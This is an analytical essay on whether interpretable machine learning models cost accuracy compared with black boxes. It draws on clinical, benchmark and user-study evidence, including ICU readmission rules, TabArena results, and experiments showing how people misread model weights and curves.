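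The score shows how useful a readable model can be to a busy doctor. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because Ustun and Rudin compared it mainly with other ways of building short scores. A neurologist also has to recognise the patterns in the EEG before anyone can add up the points, so the most complicated part of the prediction is still done by a person. A neural network that worked from the raw signal would do a different task, and might find patterns that neurologists have no name for.

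### Leaving intensive care in Leiden

A hospital that discharges someone from intensive care too early may have to readmit them in worse condition. Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups*, built a model of readmission risk from 12,172 admissions to Leiden University Medical Center between 2011 and 2020. The algorithm reduced 550 features per patient to five rules.

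| Patients | Readmitted within a week |
|---|---|
| High urea, and fast breathing on the last day | 22% |
| High urea and slow blood clotting | 20% |
| Very high white blood cell count on the last day | 16% |
| At least six potassium tests on the first day, no heart or chest surgery | 13% |
| At least two platelet tests on the first day, normal to low urea at the end, heart or chest surgery | 2% |
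| None of the above | 6% |

These rules have no order, unlike those in a CORELS list, so a doctor can read the third rule without checking whether the first two apply. If a patient meets several rules, the model pools everyone who meets at least one of them and uses the share who were readmitted.

This pooling can give odd results. The first rule covers 494 patients in the training data and the third covers 464. If very few patients met both, someone who did would have a predicted risk of

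(494 × 0.223 + 464 × 0.162)/958 ≈ 19%

which is lower than if they had met only the first rule. The algorithm favours rules that give similar risks where they overlap, and Yang and colleagues say that in earlier tests the differences were usually tiny. Still, a doctor would expect two warning signs to be worse than one.

Leiden University's *Doctors need an AI model they can understand* (August 2026) presented a rule-based model as accurate and understandable to doctors. The model performed better than the study's other rule-based methods, one of which needed 846 rules, but not as well as the black boxes.

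| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.727 |
| Five unordered rules | 0.705 |
| Greedy decision tree (27 rules) | 0.686 |

Boosted trees ranked 47 more pairs of patients correctly in every thousand than the five rules did. The test set had only 2,435 patients, about 7% of whom were readmitted, so the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger. Yang told the university that it mattered more whether the outcome was "logical and well-founded" than whether his model was the most accurate. That priority is reasonable for a tool that supports a doctor's judgement, but it means accepting a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that Rudin says is usually unnecessary.

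The comparison also doesn't show how small the loss could be, because Yang and colleagues did not test an additive model or an optimised scoring system, either of which might have come closer to boosted trees. Five rules put every patient into one of a few risk groups, which makes it hard to rank patients within a group.

Anyone who reads the rules will notice that two of them count tests. Doctors order more potassium tests when they are worried about a patient, so the fourth rule partly predicts readmission from the doctors' concern. If the hospital began testing everyone six times a day, the rule would apply to nearly all patients without heart or chest surgery and its 13% would no longer be right. The data also lacked do-not-resuscitate orders. Yang and colleagues point out that patients with such orders don't return to intensive care, so some very ill people may look safe to discharge,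 much as the asthmatics did. Reading the rules doesn't reveal this problem, because the missing orders don't appear in any of them.

*Towards Interactive Rule Learning for ICU Readmission Analysis* describes an earlier pilot in which a hospital expert flagged rules with clinically irrelevant variables so that the algorithm could revise them. But the 2025 evaluation used past records from a single hospital and didn't test whether doctors who see the rules make better decisions.

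### The Fragile Families challenge

A simple model and a complex one can also tie because neither has much to learn from the data. Salganik and colleagues reported the clearest example in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Researchers had collected almost 13,000 variables about each family by the time the child was nine. The challenge was to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and its level of material hardship.

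The 160 teams received the outcomes for half of the families and used many kinds of machine learning to predict the rest. The organisers compared their predictions with those of a regression on four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

The best entries were only slightly better than this regression. They explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Explaining 20% of the variation reduces the typical error by about 11% compared with guessing the average for everyone, since √0.8 is about 0.89. For the other four outcomes, the reduction was less than 3%.

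Rudin's narrower claim holds here, because the four-variable regression was almost as accurate as machine learning. But neither was good at predicting what would happen to a family. A city deciding which families to help before they were evicted would have reason to prefer the regression because it is readable, but the poor accuracy would be a reason to use neither model.

The results don't prove that these outcomes are unpredictable in principle. Teams had data on about 2,000 families and several times as many variables, which makes it very hard to separate real patterns from coincidences with a complex model. The survey may also have missed the most important factors, such as a landlord's decision to sell. But the teams made similar predictions and tended to be wrong about the same families, which suggests that the data and the outcomes limited accuracy more than any team's choice of method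 did. More families or better variables might improve every model equally, or they might reveal a difference between models that the challenge was too small to detect.

Rearrest may be a similar case. In Broward County, models ranging from one with two features to a commercial questionnaire were right about two-thirds of the time, but their similar accuracy could reflect how little anyone can predict from such records. The pneumonia data are better evidence that simple models can predict well. Boosted trees reached an AUC of 0.85, so the data contained plenty of predictive information, and the additive model did at least as well.

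## How large the accuracy cost is, and where black boxes win

Researchers have run many models on many datasets to measure how much accuracy people usually lose by using a readable one. Single cases can't show this, because people choose which ones to write about. The loss is small on most tabular datasets and large on a few, but the headline figures are easy to misread.

### Almost 70%, in both directions

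In INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, researchers summarize for a general audience a study they did with Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp. The article says that on almost 70% of nearly 100 datasets, from pricing to medical diagnosis, a readable model could be used without sacrificing accuracy. But the study reports nearly the same percentage for the opposite result: the best black box beat the best readable model on 69% of its 90 datasets.

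The 69% is based on the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, so the summary may refer to another measure. It may also count small losses as no loss, or have the figure backwards. Until someone clears this up, nobody should cite the study as showing that readable models lose no accuracy 70% of the time.

The study counted a model as readable only if it was a decision tree, rule set or logistic regression with at most seven leaves, rules or coefficients. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer, support vector machines that separate the two outcomes with a curved boundary, and trees, rule sets and regressions with more than 50 elements. The study left out additive models and boosted trees, so neither side had its strongest candidate. It also picked each side's best model by its results on the test data, which favours the side with more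 candidates because one of them is more likely to score well by chance.

The size of the accuracy loss is more informative than the share of wins. Readable models lost little accuracy on most datasets and a great deal on a few, and they won easily on a few others. The loss tended to be larger when a straight line separated the outcomes poorly and smaller when the data were noisy, as the theory about noise predicts. Some datasets were simulated, and a simulated outcome can depend on an exact combination of inputs, so the largest losses may be unusual in practice.

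The researchers also used small surrogates of the best black box to make the predictions. On average, these did slightly better than readable models trained on the real outcomes, perhaps because the black box had already filtered out some noise. Rudin's objection to surrogates doesn't apply to this use, because nobody has to trust them as descriptions of the black box.

### Additive models against boosted trees

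Additive models are a better test of how little accuracy a readable model can lose. Billa and colleagues report that Kruschel and others, in a comparison focused on additive models, found strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but used a narrow selection of datasets.

Billa and colleagues' own comparison covers 216 datasets, but it can't measure how much accuracy interpretable models lose relative to black boxes, because they consider all 16 methods it tests interpretable. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, usually performed best when the outcome was a quantity. No method consistently performed best on yes-or-no outcomes, so an analyst who tries only one interpretable classifier may overestimate the loss in accuracy.

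*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful comparison. It uses 51 of the 1,053 datasets reviewed from earlier benchmarks, after excluding duplicates, simulated data, images converted into tables and prediction tasks with no real use. It compares 16 models, including an EBM and a linear model, and tests nearly all of them with their default settings and 200 random ones. It also tests ensembles that average the predictions of several versions of the same model.

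The ranking had 44 entries, with default, tuned and ensembled versions of a model counted separately. The EBM's best version came 22nd and the linear model's came 39th. When only each model's best version is counted, the EBM came 11th of 16, ahead of random forests, and the linear model came second to last.

The EBM's AUCs were usually close to the leaders', despite its mediocre rank. Erickson and colleagues give separate results for the 30 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. On nine of them, the ensembled EBM matched or beat the best of three ensembled boosted-tree packages. The median gap in AUC was about 0.003, and the EBM was at least 0.01 behind on five datasets. The table shows some of the closest results and the five largest gaps.

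| What the model predicts | Linear | EBM | Best boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on a loan secured on a home | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Default on a credit card | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 |
| Hospital readmission of diabetic patients | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 |
| Biological response to a molecule (Bioresponse) | 0.793 | 0.866 | 0.876 |
| Whether a telecoms customer will buy a service | 0.796 | 0.833 | 0.845 |
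| Defects in software | 0.724 | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 |
| Employees' access to company resources | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.883 |

The first row concerns the same kind of loan as the FICO challenge, and the readable model again loses no accuracy. But on the coupon data, which come from a 2017 paper on readable rule sets that Rudin co-wrote, boosted trees rank 38 more pairs correctly in every thousand than the readable model. Whether someone wants a coupon for a bar probably depends on a combination of the hour, the passengers and the driver's habits, which is hard to capture with separate curves and a few heatmaps.

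On the employee-access data, the choice of black box also mattered a great deal. CatBoost, the best package, reached 0.883, but LightGBM reached only 0.858. The linear model beat the EBM, so the loss from using the best readable model was 0.032 rather than the EBM's 0.041.

The gaps were often larger when the outcome was a physical quantity. The EBM's typical error in predicting aerofoil noise was 1.94, compared with 1.33 for the best boosted trees and 1.07 for the best model of any kind. On a protein structure dataset, the figures were 4.23, 3.38 and 2.91. In a wind tunnel, the inputs almost completely determine the outcome, so a flexible model can learn much more from wind tunnel data than from credit records. But the EBM's typical error in predicting medical insurance costs was slightly lower than that of every other single model.

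The benchmark is limited as evidence about courts and hospitals. Erickson and colleagues left out datasets that raised obvious ethical concerns, and they used only tasks for which a random split is appropriate, so the results don't show which models hold up best as patients or borrowers change. No one reworked the features either, although Rudin says that doing so produced most of the improvement on the New York power grid. The ensembled EBM is also harder to read than a single one, but ensembling usually added little to its AUC and added nothing on the home loans.

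### Why rankings exaggerate small differences

TabArena ranks models mainly by Elo, a rating system from chess. It treats each dataset as a contest between every pair of models, and a model rated 400 points higher than another should win ten times for every loss. LightGBM's best version scored 1,532 and the EBM's scored 1,292, so LightGBM should win on about 80% of datasets.

Ranking models by AUC counts a win by 0.001 as much as a win by 0.04. On the credit card data, the EBM came ninth out of 15, but its AUC was 0.784 and the winner's was only 0.788. This means the EBM orders only four fewer pairs of customers correctly in every thousand than the winner does.

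A model can also rank higher by chance. On a small German credit dataset, the best boosted trees had an AUC 0.009 higher than the EBM's, but each model's AUC varied by about 0.02 from one split of the data to another. Adding more black boxes to the comparison can also lower the EBM's rank without changing its predictions.

Erickson and colleagues also report "improvability", the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than a given model's. This measures the size of a win, but it can exaggerate it when both models are very accurate. The EBM had an AUC of 0.986 for predicting whether airline passengers were satisfied, and the best single models had 0.995. The error, measured as the distance from a perfect AUC of 1, falls from 0.014 to 0.005, an improvement of 64%. For diabetic patients, an increase in AUC from 0.665 to 0.672 reduces the error by only 2%. Yet the better models correctly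 rank nine more pairs per thousand in the first case and seven more in the second.

### What one point of AUC is worth

An AUC gap of 0.01 means that one model correctly ranks one more pair in every hundred, where a pair is one person with the outcome and one without. But hospitals and lenders choose a threshold and act on everyone above it, so the number of decisions that change depends on that threshold and on how common the outcome is.

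The table compares two hypothetical models that predict a disease in 100,000 people, one with an AUC of 0.80 and the other with 0.79. It shows how many more people with the disease the weaker model misses when both models' thresholds produce the same number of false alarms. The calculation assumes that each model's scores form a bell curve for people with the disease and another, equally wide, for people without it.

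| Healthy people flagged | 1% have the disease | 20% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 200 |
| 10% | 20 | 390 |
| 50% | 10 | 200 |

The same one-point gap can therefore mean anywhere from 10 to about 390 additional missed cases. When the disease is rare, there are few cases to miss. The threshold matters because the models differ most when many sick people score close to it. Both models miss most sick people at a very strict threshold and catch most of them at a very lenient one.

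The models needn't differ so regularly, and the one with the lower AUC may be better for a particular decision. Suppose two of ten patients have sepsis. Model X ranks them first and sixth, and model Y ranks them second and fourth. Of the 16 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, X orders 12 correctly, an AUC of 0.75, and Y orders 13, an AUC of 0.81. If a nurse has time to check only the top-ranked patient, she finds a case of sepsis using X but not using Y. If she can check the top four, she finds both cases using Y but only one using X.

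A hospital choosing between an EBM and boosted trees should therefore compare them on its own patients, at the threshold it expects to use, and count the patients whose treatment would change. A median gap of 0.003 suggests that the count will often be small. But a gap of that size might cost a large bank a lot of money, and the bank would have enough customers to measure the difference precisely.

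### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which Jia and colleagues used to choose terms for an EBM, now often outperform boosted trees, previously the strongest black box on many tables. TabPFN is pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables, each with its own hidden relationship between the features and the outcome. To predict outcomes for a new table, it takes in the training rows, their outcomes and the rows to be predicted all at once.

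In Erickson and colleagues' 2025 results, the foundation models were already strong on small datasets. For home loans, the best of them barely improved on the EBM, with an AUC of 0.801 compared with 0.799. The gaps were larger on two other datasets. For bankruptcies of Polish companies, the best foundation model reached 0.981, compared with 0.964 for the EBM and 0.960 for the best boosted trees. For software defects, it reached 0.776, compared with 0.736 for the EBM.

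If the EBM is compared with the best single model of any kind, including foundation models and other neural networks, its median gap on the 30 yes-or-no datasets rises from about 0.003 to 0.007. It trails by at least 0.01 on 12 datasets instead of five. This comparison somewhat overstates the loss because it uses test results to pick the best of more than a dozen models.

Newer versions of TabPFN handle much larger tables. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), a report by its developer, Prior Labs, recommends this version for tables of up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 features, five times as many rows as the previous version. According to Grinsztajn (2026), TabPFN-3 works with up to a million training rows and beats every other model on TabArena by a significant margin. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that every method in TabArena's top ten is now either a tabular foundation model or a system that automatically tunes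 and combines many models.

It is harder to tell how much these models have widened the accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes. TabPFN-2.5 beat XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree package, on 100% of small and medium-sized classification datasets, but XGBoost was running on its default settings, with which it ranked below a tuned EBM in the 2025 results. TabPFN-3.5 is 84 Elo points ahead of TabFM, a rival foundation model, which implies that it wins on about 62% of datasets but doesn't show by how much. A more direct measure would be the gap in AUC on each dataset between the best readable model and the newest TabPFN. TabArena could provide this, since *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists EBMs and logistic regression among the models TabArena still evaluates.

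These models weaken one of Rudin's arguments. In 2019 she relied on the observation that no algorithm is clearly best on most tabular problems, but one kind of model now leads consistently. Her claim that the loss in accuracy is usually negligible could still be true, because a model can lead on most datasets by tiny margins.

A foundation model is also harder to understand than boosted trees. TabPFN-2.5's classifier has 24 layers, and its prediction for one borrower can depend on every borrower in the training table. Prior Labs can convert the model into a smaller neural network or a collection of trees fitted to one dataset. The converted model makes predictions much faster but is still a black box.

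### Images and raw signals

Readable models are most likely to lose accuracy on images and other raw signals, where a curve showing the effect of a single pixel would be useless. INSEAD Knowledge recommends trying simple models first, but says a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option for tasks such as face detection and diagnosis from medical images.

The bird classifiers that Rudin's group builds are *prototype networks*, whose reasoning has the form "this looks like that". A typical one works as follows:

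1. Layers of an ordinary neural network turn a photograph into a grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers.
2. The network compares every patch with a set of prototypes, which are patches from training photographs, such as the head of a particular sparrow.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity of the closest match.
4. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

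Suppose the sparrow has two prototypes, a head with a weight of 2 and a wing with a weight of 1. If their best matches in a new photograph have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, the sparrow's score is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.3. If the wren scores 1.4, the network classifies the bird as a sparrow, and a birdwatcher can look at the two pairs of patches that produced the sparrow's score.

Only the network's last steps are readable, though. Where a birdwatcher sees two similar heads, the network is comparing two lists of numbers that no one can interpret, and those lists may be similar because of the lighting. Rudin calls the whole network interpretable, but that requires a looser standard than the one a points score meets.

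For mammograms, Rudin's team studied a black box called Mirai and then built a simpler model, AsymMirai, that compares the left and right breasts. A radiologist can look at the area where the two sides differ most and judge whether the difference seems worrying. But a model that relies on asymmetry will tend to miss signs that look the same on both sides, such as dense tissue.

INFORMS says AsymMirai performs "nearly as well", which could mean very different numbers of missed cancers. Suppose a model with an AUC of 0.80 is used to screen 100,000 women, 500 of whom will develop cancer. With the same bell curves as before and 10% of healthy women flagged, a drop in AUC to 0.79 would mean missing about 10 more cancers, and a drop to 0.75 about 46 more. A clinic would need to know which drop is closer to the real one before deciding whether a visible reason for each warning is worth the additional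 missed cancers.

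## How simple models can mislead the people who read them

Showing people a reason for each prediction justifies losing some accuracy only if they understand the reason and notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this on members of the public, teachers, property workers and data scientists, and the results are less encouraging than advocates of interpretable models might expect. Part of the problem is careless reading, but even a careful reader can get a false idea of the world from a weight, curve or branch that describes the model's calculation exactly.

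### Pricing flats in New York

For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues paid 3,800 people online to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Everyone saw the same flats, the same eight facts about each and essentially the same predictions, so differences between the groups' answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

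In the first of four experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each flat, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, unsurprisingly, since $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot is easy to remember. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of participants who used the eight-feature black box were to its predictions. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were on ordinary flats.

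The last two flats were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because each bathroom added $350,000 regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's weights gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth to match typical American prices, gave similar results.

This is close to the situation Rudin has in mind when she argues that a judge can combine a readable score with facts it leaves out. The two-feature model did not use the number of bedrooms, its weights made that obvious, and the number was on the screen. People who could see the model's workings still corrected it less than people who could not.

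Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the flat itself. In the third experiment, people priced all the flats before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights no longer did worse. In the fourth, some people saw a red warning that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning. The warning improved people's estimates and essentially removed the difference between those who could see the weights and those who couldn't. The researchers knew which flats were unusual, but a hospital would need a second model to flag unusual patients, and that model would miss some.

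The participants were also lay people who were paid a small flat fee and had nothing else at stake. A loan officer who used the same score every day might learn when to distrust it.

### Teachers and property workers

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues recruited people closer to the intended users for *It's Just Not That Simple*, 168 who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. The education group saw systems that predict which pupils will fail, so that a school can offer them tutoring. The property group saw systems that pick out expensive houses for tax inspectors to visit. Each person used one black box (a random forest, with or without SHAP charts) and one interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear regression).

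For each model, people predicted its output for one pupil or house, then named the feature that most influenced the model's outputs overall. Neither task showed a significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models, and people rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

This comparison somewhat favored the black boxes. Everyone saw an overview of how important each feature was, so people given the black box without SHAP could answer from a short list, while the others also had a tree, formula or chart to digest. One question of each kind per model is also a weak test of understanding, and random guessing would get the first question right half the time. The results also varied by task. In the school task, people predicted the black box without SHAP better than any other model, but in the housing task they did significantly worse with it than with the tree.

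Bell and colleagues suggest that a black box may often be both the most accurate model and the easiest to understand. But in the housing task, the most accurate black box was a boosted-tree model that no participant saw. Participants saw a random forest instead, and it was no more precise than the decision tree among the top quarter of houses, the share that inspectors could visit.

People misread the tree most clearly when they had to name its most important feature. Many picked the one at the top or one near the bottom, even though the overview indicated otherwise. In the housing task, 30 of the 76 people with a tree chose living area, 24 chose the size of the house above ground and 20 chose its grade. With linear regression, 71 of 84 chose the grade. People were much less confused in the school task, where 65 of the 83 with a tree chose the pupil's first-year grade, which was also the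 usual answer for the other models. Bell and colleagues consider the question flawed, because people saw a single pupil or house but were asked about the whole model.

A feature's position in a decision tree is a poor guide to its importance. In the earlier example of two drugs that cause a reaction only in patients who take exactly one of them, either drug can go at the top of the tree without changing any prediction.

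### Data scientists and a false spike

Experts may misread models too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Six used an additive model and five used boosted trees with SHAP. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age.

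Only four of the 11 questioned the jump. One person using the additive model said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Three noticed that the data recorded education twice, and one noticed that three different labels meant the same kind of employer. On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

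The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. At most 5.6% could accurately say what the score on a chart's axis meant, and respondents generally thought the model was ready to use.

The survey also had good results for additive models. Their users read the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than SHAP users. They were also less confident that the model was reasonable when the researchers shuffled the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most. Rich Caruana, who led the pneumonia study, co-authored the survey, so the poor results don't come from opponents of additive models.

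Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, compared having such charts with having none. They asked 119 machine learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. People with charts from an additive model or SHAP spent a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Kaur and colleagues suggest that people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough, and that charts help them find one quickly. These figures combine the two kinds of chart, so they are evidence against explaining a black box as much as against reading an additive model.

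None of these experiments tested judges or doctors on real cases, but they do show that the claim that people can read a model needs to be tested on the people who will use it.

### Weights that look like causes

Even a careful reader can mistake a feature's weight for the total effect that changing the feature would have on the score. Suppose a heart disease score adds one point for every 10 units of blood pressure and subtracts one point for regular exercise. A patient might conclude that taking up exercise would lower her score by one point. But if exercise also lowers her blood pressure by 20 units, her score will fall by three points.

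The score may still predict well for patients as they are. The mistake is to change one feature while holding fixed another that depends on it. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) proposes drawing a diagram of which features affect which, then fitting a readable model for each feature that has causes in the diagram. To estimate the effect of exercise, an analyst first predicts the patient's new blood pressure, then uses it to predict her risk. Zapata Gonzalez reports competitive accuracy but concedes that nobody can confirm in practice that the diagram is exactly right.

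Weights can also absorb the effects of factors a model leaves out. An owner who reads $350,000 per bathroom as the profit from building one would probably overestimate it, because flats with more bathrooms tend to have more bedrooms too, and the two-feature model has no weight for bedrooms. Similarly, the pneumonia model's asthma term reflected the extra care that asthmatics received.

### Weights that can be swapped

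Correlated features can make a readable model's weights unstable, just as they can with SHAP rankings. Suppose everyone in a lender's records left school at 18. With suitable constants, the three models below then give identical predictions for all of them. The numbers are changes in the log-odds of default.

| | Each year of age | Each year since leaving school |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −0.04 | 0 |
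| Model 2 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Model 3 | −0.10 | +0.06 |

A reader of model 3 will think the risk rises with time since leaving school, while a reader of model 2 will think it falls. The models' predictions differ only for people who left school at an unusual age. For a 40-year-old who left school at 28, the odds of default are about 50% higher under model 2 than under model 1, and about 45% lower under model 3.

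A milder case occurred in the eight-feature model of New York flats, which gave the total number of rooms a negative weight to offset its correlation with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think some participants may have mistaken this for an error and trusted the model less.

Real features rarely match so exactly, but near-matches are enough to produce almost equally accurate models that give different explanations. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, simulated an outcome that depends directly on three features. They fitted one additive model to those three, then another with one of them replaced by a feature that affects the outcome only through other features. The typical error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539. A reader of the second model would see a clear curve for a feature with no direct effect,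 and would have no reason to suspect that another model predicts about as well without it.

Some training methods deal with this by keeping only one of a group of correlated features. This makes the model shorter and more stable, but the choice between identical features is arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues prefer to show experts several good models, in effect a sample from the Rashomon set, and let them choose. That works better for an analyst with time to compare models than for a judge, who would have more to read when a single model already seems to overload people. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models of bicycle rentals can predict about equally well with visibly different curves, and considers matching the model to the individual user. Two judges might then see different models that both fit the same data.

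### Curves that point the wrong way

An additive curve can mislead even about the direction of an effect. One of Zhang and colleagues' formulas fits an invented bicycle workshop that buys frames and sets of wheels for £0.10 each and earns £1 for every complete bicycle:

profit = min(frames, wheel sets) − 0.1 × frames − 0.1 × wheel sets

The workshop usually buys about as many frames as wheel sets, so its records show profit rising with both. An additive model without pairs would give each curve an upward slope of about 0.4, and the owner might conclude that one more frame earns her 40p. That is a reasonable average for predicting profit, but it is wrong for deciding whether to buy another frame. If she has 100 of each, another frame alone loses 10p because there are no wheels for it, while if she has five spare sets of wheels, it earns 90p.

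A heatmap of frames and wheels together would show the real pattern. Another proposed remedy is to penalise correlation between the model's curves during training. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on the formula, the curves became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly, so it was still hard to tell what each feature contributed.

The vertical position of a curve can mislead too. Raising the whole age curve by one and lowering the whole income curve by one changes no prediction, but it makes age appear to add more risk. Software can fix this by setting each curve's average to zero.

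Jagged curves also take more mental effort to read. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) used the number of peaks and troughs in a curve to predict how much effort it takes to read, drawing on ratings from 57 people and a set of 144 plots. An analyst could use these predictions to choose the smoother of two equally accurate models. But the ratings measure how hard people found the plots, and someone may find a smooth curve easy and still misread it, as the workshop owner did.

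### Reasons that aren't reasons

A path through a decision tree looks like a list of reasons, but some of its conditions may have nothing to do with the result. Suppose a lender uses this tree:

1. Has the applicant missed any payments? If so, refuse.
2. If not, is the applicant's income at least £20,000? If so, approve.
3. If not, does the applicant have more than £1,000 in savings? If so, approve. Otherwise, refuse.

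The lender refuses a woman with no missed payments, an income of £15,000 and savings of £500. The first of the three conditions on her path through the decision tree is that she has missed no payments. If the lender copied the path into a letter, it would tell her she was refused partly because she had always paid on time. But her payment record isn't a reason for the refusal, because the lender would also have refused her if she had missed payments.

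Searching for an optimal tree doesn't remove this problem. Each of the three features changes the prediction for some applicants, so no tree with fewer questions makes the same predictions. But a program can shorten the path after training. It drops one condition at a time and checks whether every leaf the applicant could then reach gives the same answer. For this applicant, it would keep low income and low savings, which together guarantee a refusal.

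Rule lists have the same quirk. A defendant reaches the third rule of the Broward County list only if the first two don't apply. But those two rules also predict an arrest, so failing to match them is not part of the reason for the prediction.

A tree can also be much more reliable for some people than for others. Suppose 900 people fall into leaves that are right 95% of the time and 100 fall into a leaf that is right 55% of the time. The tree is 91% accurate overall, but for those 100 people its prediction is little better than a coin toss, and their path looks as authoritative as anyone else's. In *Improving the Usefulness of Decision Trees as Explanations*, Němeček, Pevný and Marecek train a shallow tree to make the error in its worst leaf as small as possible. They then attach further models to the leaves to recover accuracy, so the combined model is only partly interpretable. Printing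 each leaf's size and accuracy beside its prediction would be a simpler first step, and would at least let those 100 people see that their prediction is unreliable.

### Harmless-looking features

People can't tell what a feature stands for just by reading the model. Suppose a risk score adds two points for living in the north of a city, where 80% of the city's black residents and 20% of its white residents live. The score doesn't include race, but black residents get an average of 1.6 points for where they live and white residents get 0.4.

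In Bell and colleagues' first models of house prices, the most important features were always zip codes, which are strongly correlated with race in the United States. The researchers removed the zip codes, partly for that reason and partly because participants wouldn't know the areas. But the remaining features included the average living area of the 15 nearest houses, which may convey much of the same information about how wealthy a neighbourhood is.

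Someone who compares average scores between groups and finds a gap can then read the model to see which line produces it. Removing that line and retraining may shift its weight to a correlated feature, so they have to compare the groups again.

### Whether visible faults get found

Defenders of interpretable models can answer that people can at least inspect the model for all these faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues make this point about their own experiment. They could design flats that the model would misprice because they could see from its weights that it would greatly overprice extra bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. Doctors also found the asthma term by inspecting the model. SHAP and LIME can also mislead people about correlated features, and they add doubt about whether the explanation matches the model.

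This reply is convincing for people who set out to look for faults and have time and some idea of what a fault would look like. It is much weaker for people who see the model and the case together and have to decide quickly, even when both groups see the same weights, as the people who designed the flats and the people who priced them did.

Better understanding seems to make people more critical. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) showed people charts of a model that recommends whether to grant loans, and found that when the model was biased, trust fell as comprehension rose. It also tested a fairer model to check whether bias was the reason. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, too, people with more machine learning experience read its charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

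Making charts interactive didn't help in the 2024 experiment, where users of interactive tools put in more effort but still gave inaccurate answers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's weights until someone asks for them, but haven't tested this. Of these remedies, their warning about unusual flats has the best evidence. Asking people for their own estimate first is also promising, although the experiment that did so changed other parts of the procedure. A court could try it with little effort or expense by having judges write down their own view of a defendant's risk before they see the score.

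## Why institutions choose black boxes, and what the law requires

Many institutions choose a black box even where a readable model would be as accurate, or nearly so. Rudin attributes this mainly to how companies make money from predictions, and partly to a shortage of people who know how to build readable models.

### What a vendor can charge for

A company that charges for predictions could lose its profits if customers switched to a short rule. The three-rule list from Broward County is about as accurate there as COMPAS, but anyone can copy it, and Rudin sees no clear way to build a business on it. In *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026), the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril argues that a mysterious black box sells, whereas nobody will pay for a few conditions that people can apply in their heads.

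COMPAS's licence shows how much money can be involved. Northpointe's *Addendum* to its contract with Wisconsin's corrections department set software fees of $445,000 for the year to June 2012 and $615,000 for the following year, plus $245,000 for 50 training courses in the first year. Besides the risk score, the software fees covered case planning, case management and reports for an unlimited number of users. The contract with Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, doesn't price the risk score separately, so we can't tell from it how much the state would have saved by using a free one.

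### A free score that courts adopted

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points score for people awaiting trial. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures paid for its development and gives it away. Researchers chose its nine factors using about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from APPR, the organisation that helps courts use the PSA. The factors, listed in the Utah Legislature's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool PSA* (2018), include the defendant's age, whether the current offence is violent, previous convictions and missed court dates.

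Stanford Law School (2019) describes three separate scales, for failing to appear in court (0 to 7), being arrested again (0 to 13) and being arrested for a violent crime (0 to 7). The first of these uses the following points:

- a charge already pending at the time of the offence: 1 point
- any previous conviction: 1 point
- missed court dates in the past two years: 2 points for one, 4 for two or more
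- any older missed court date: 1 point

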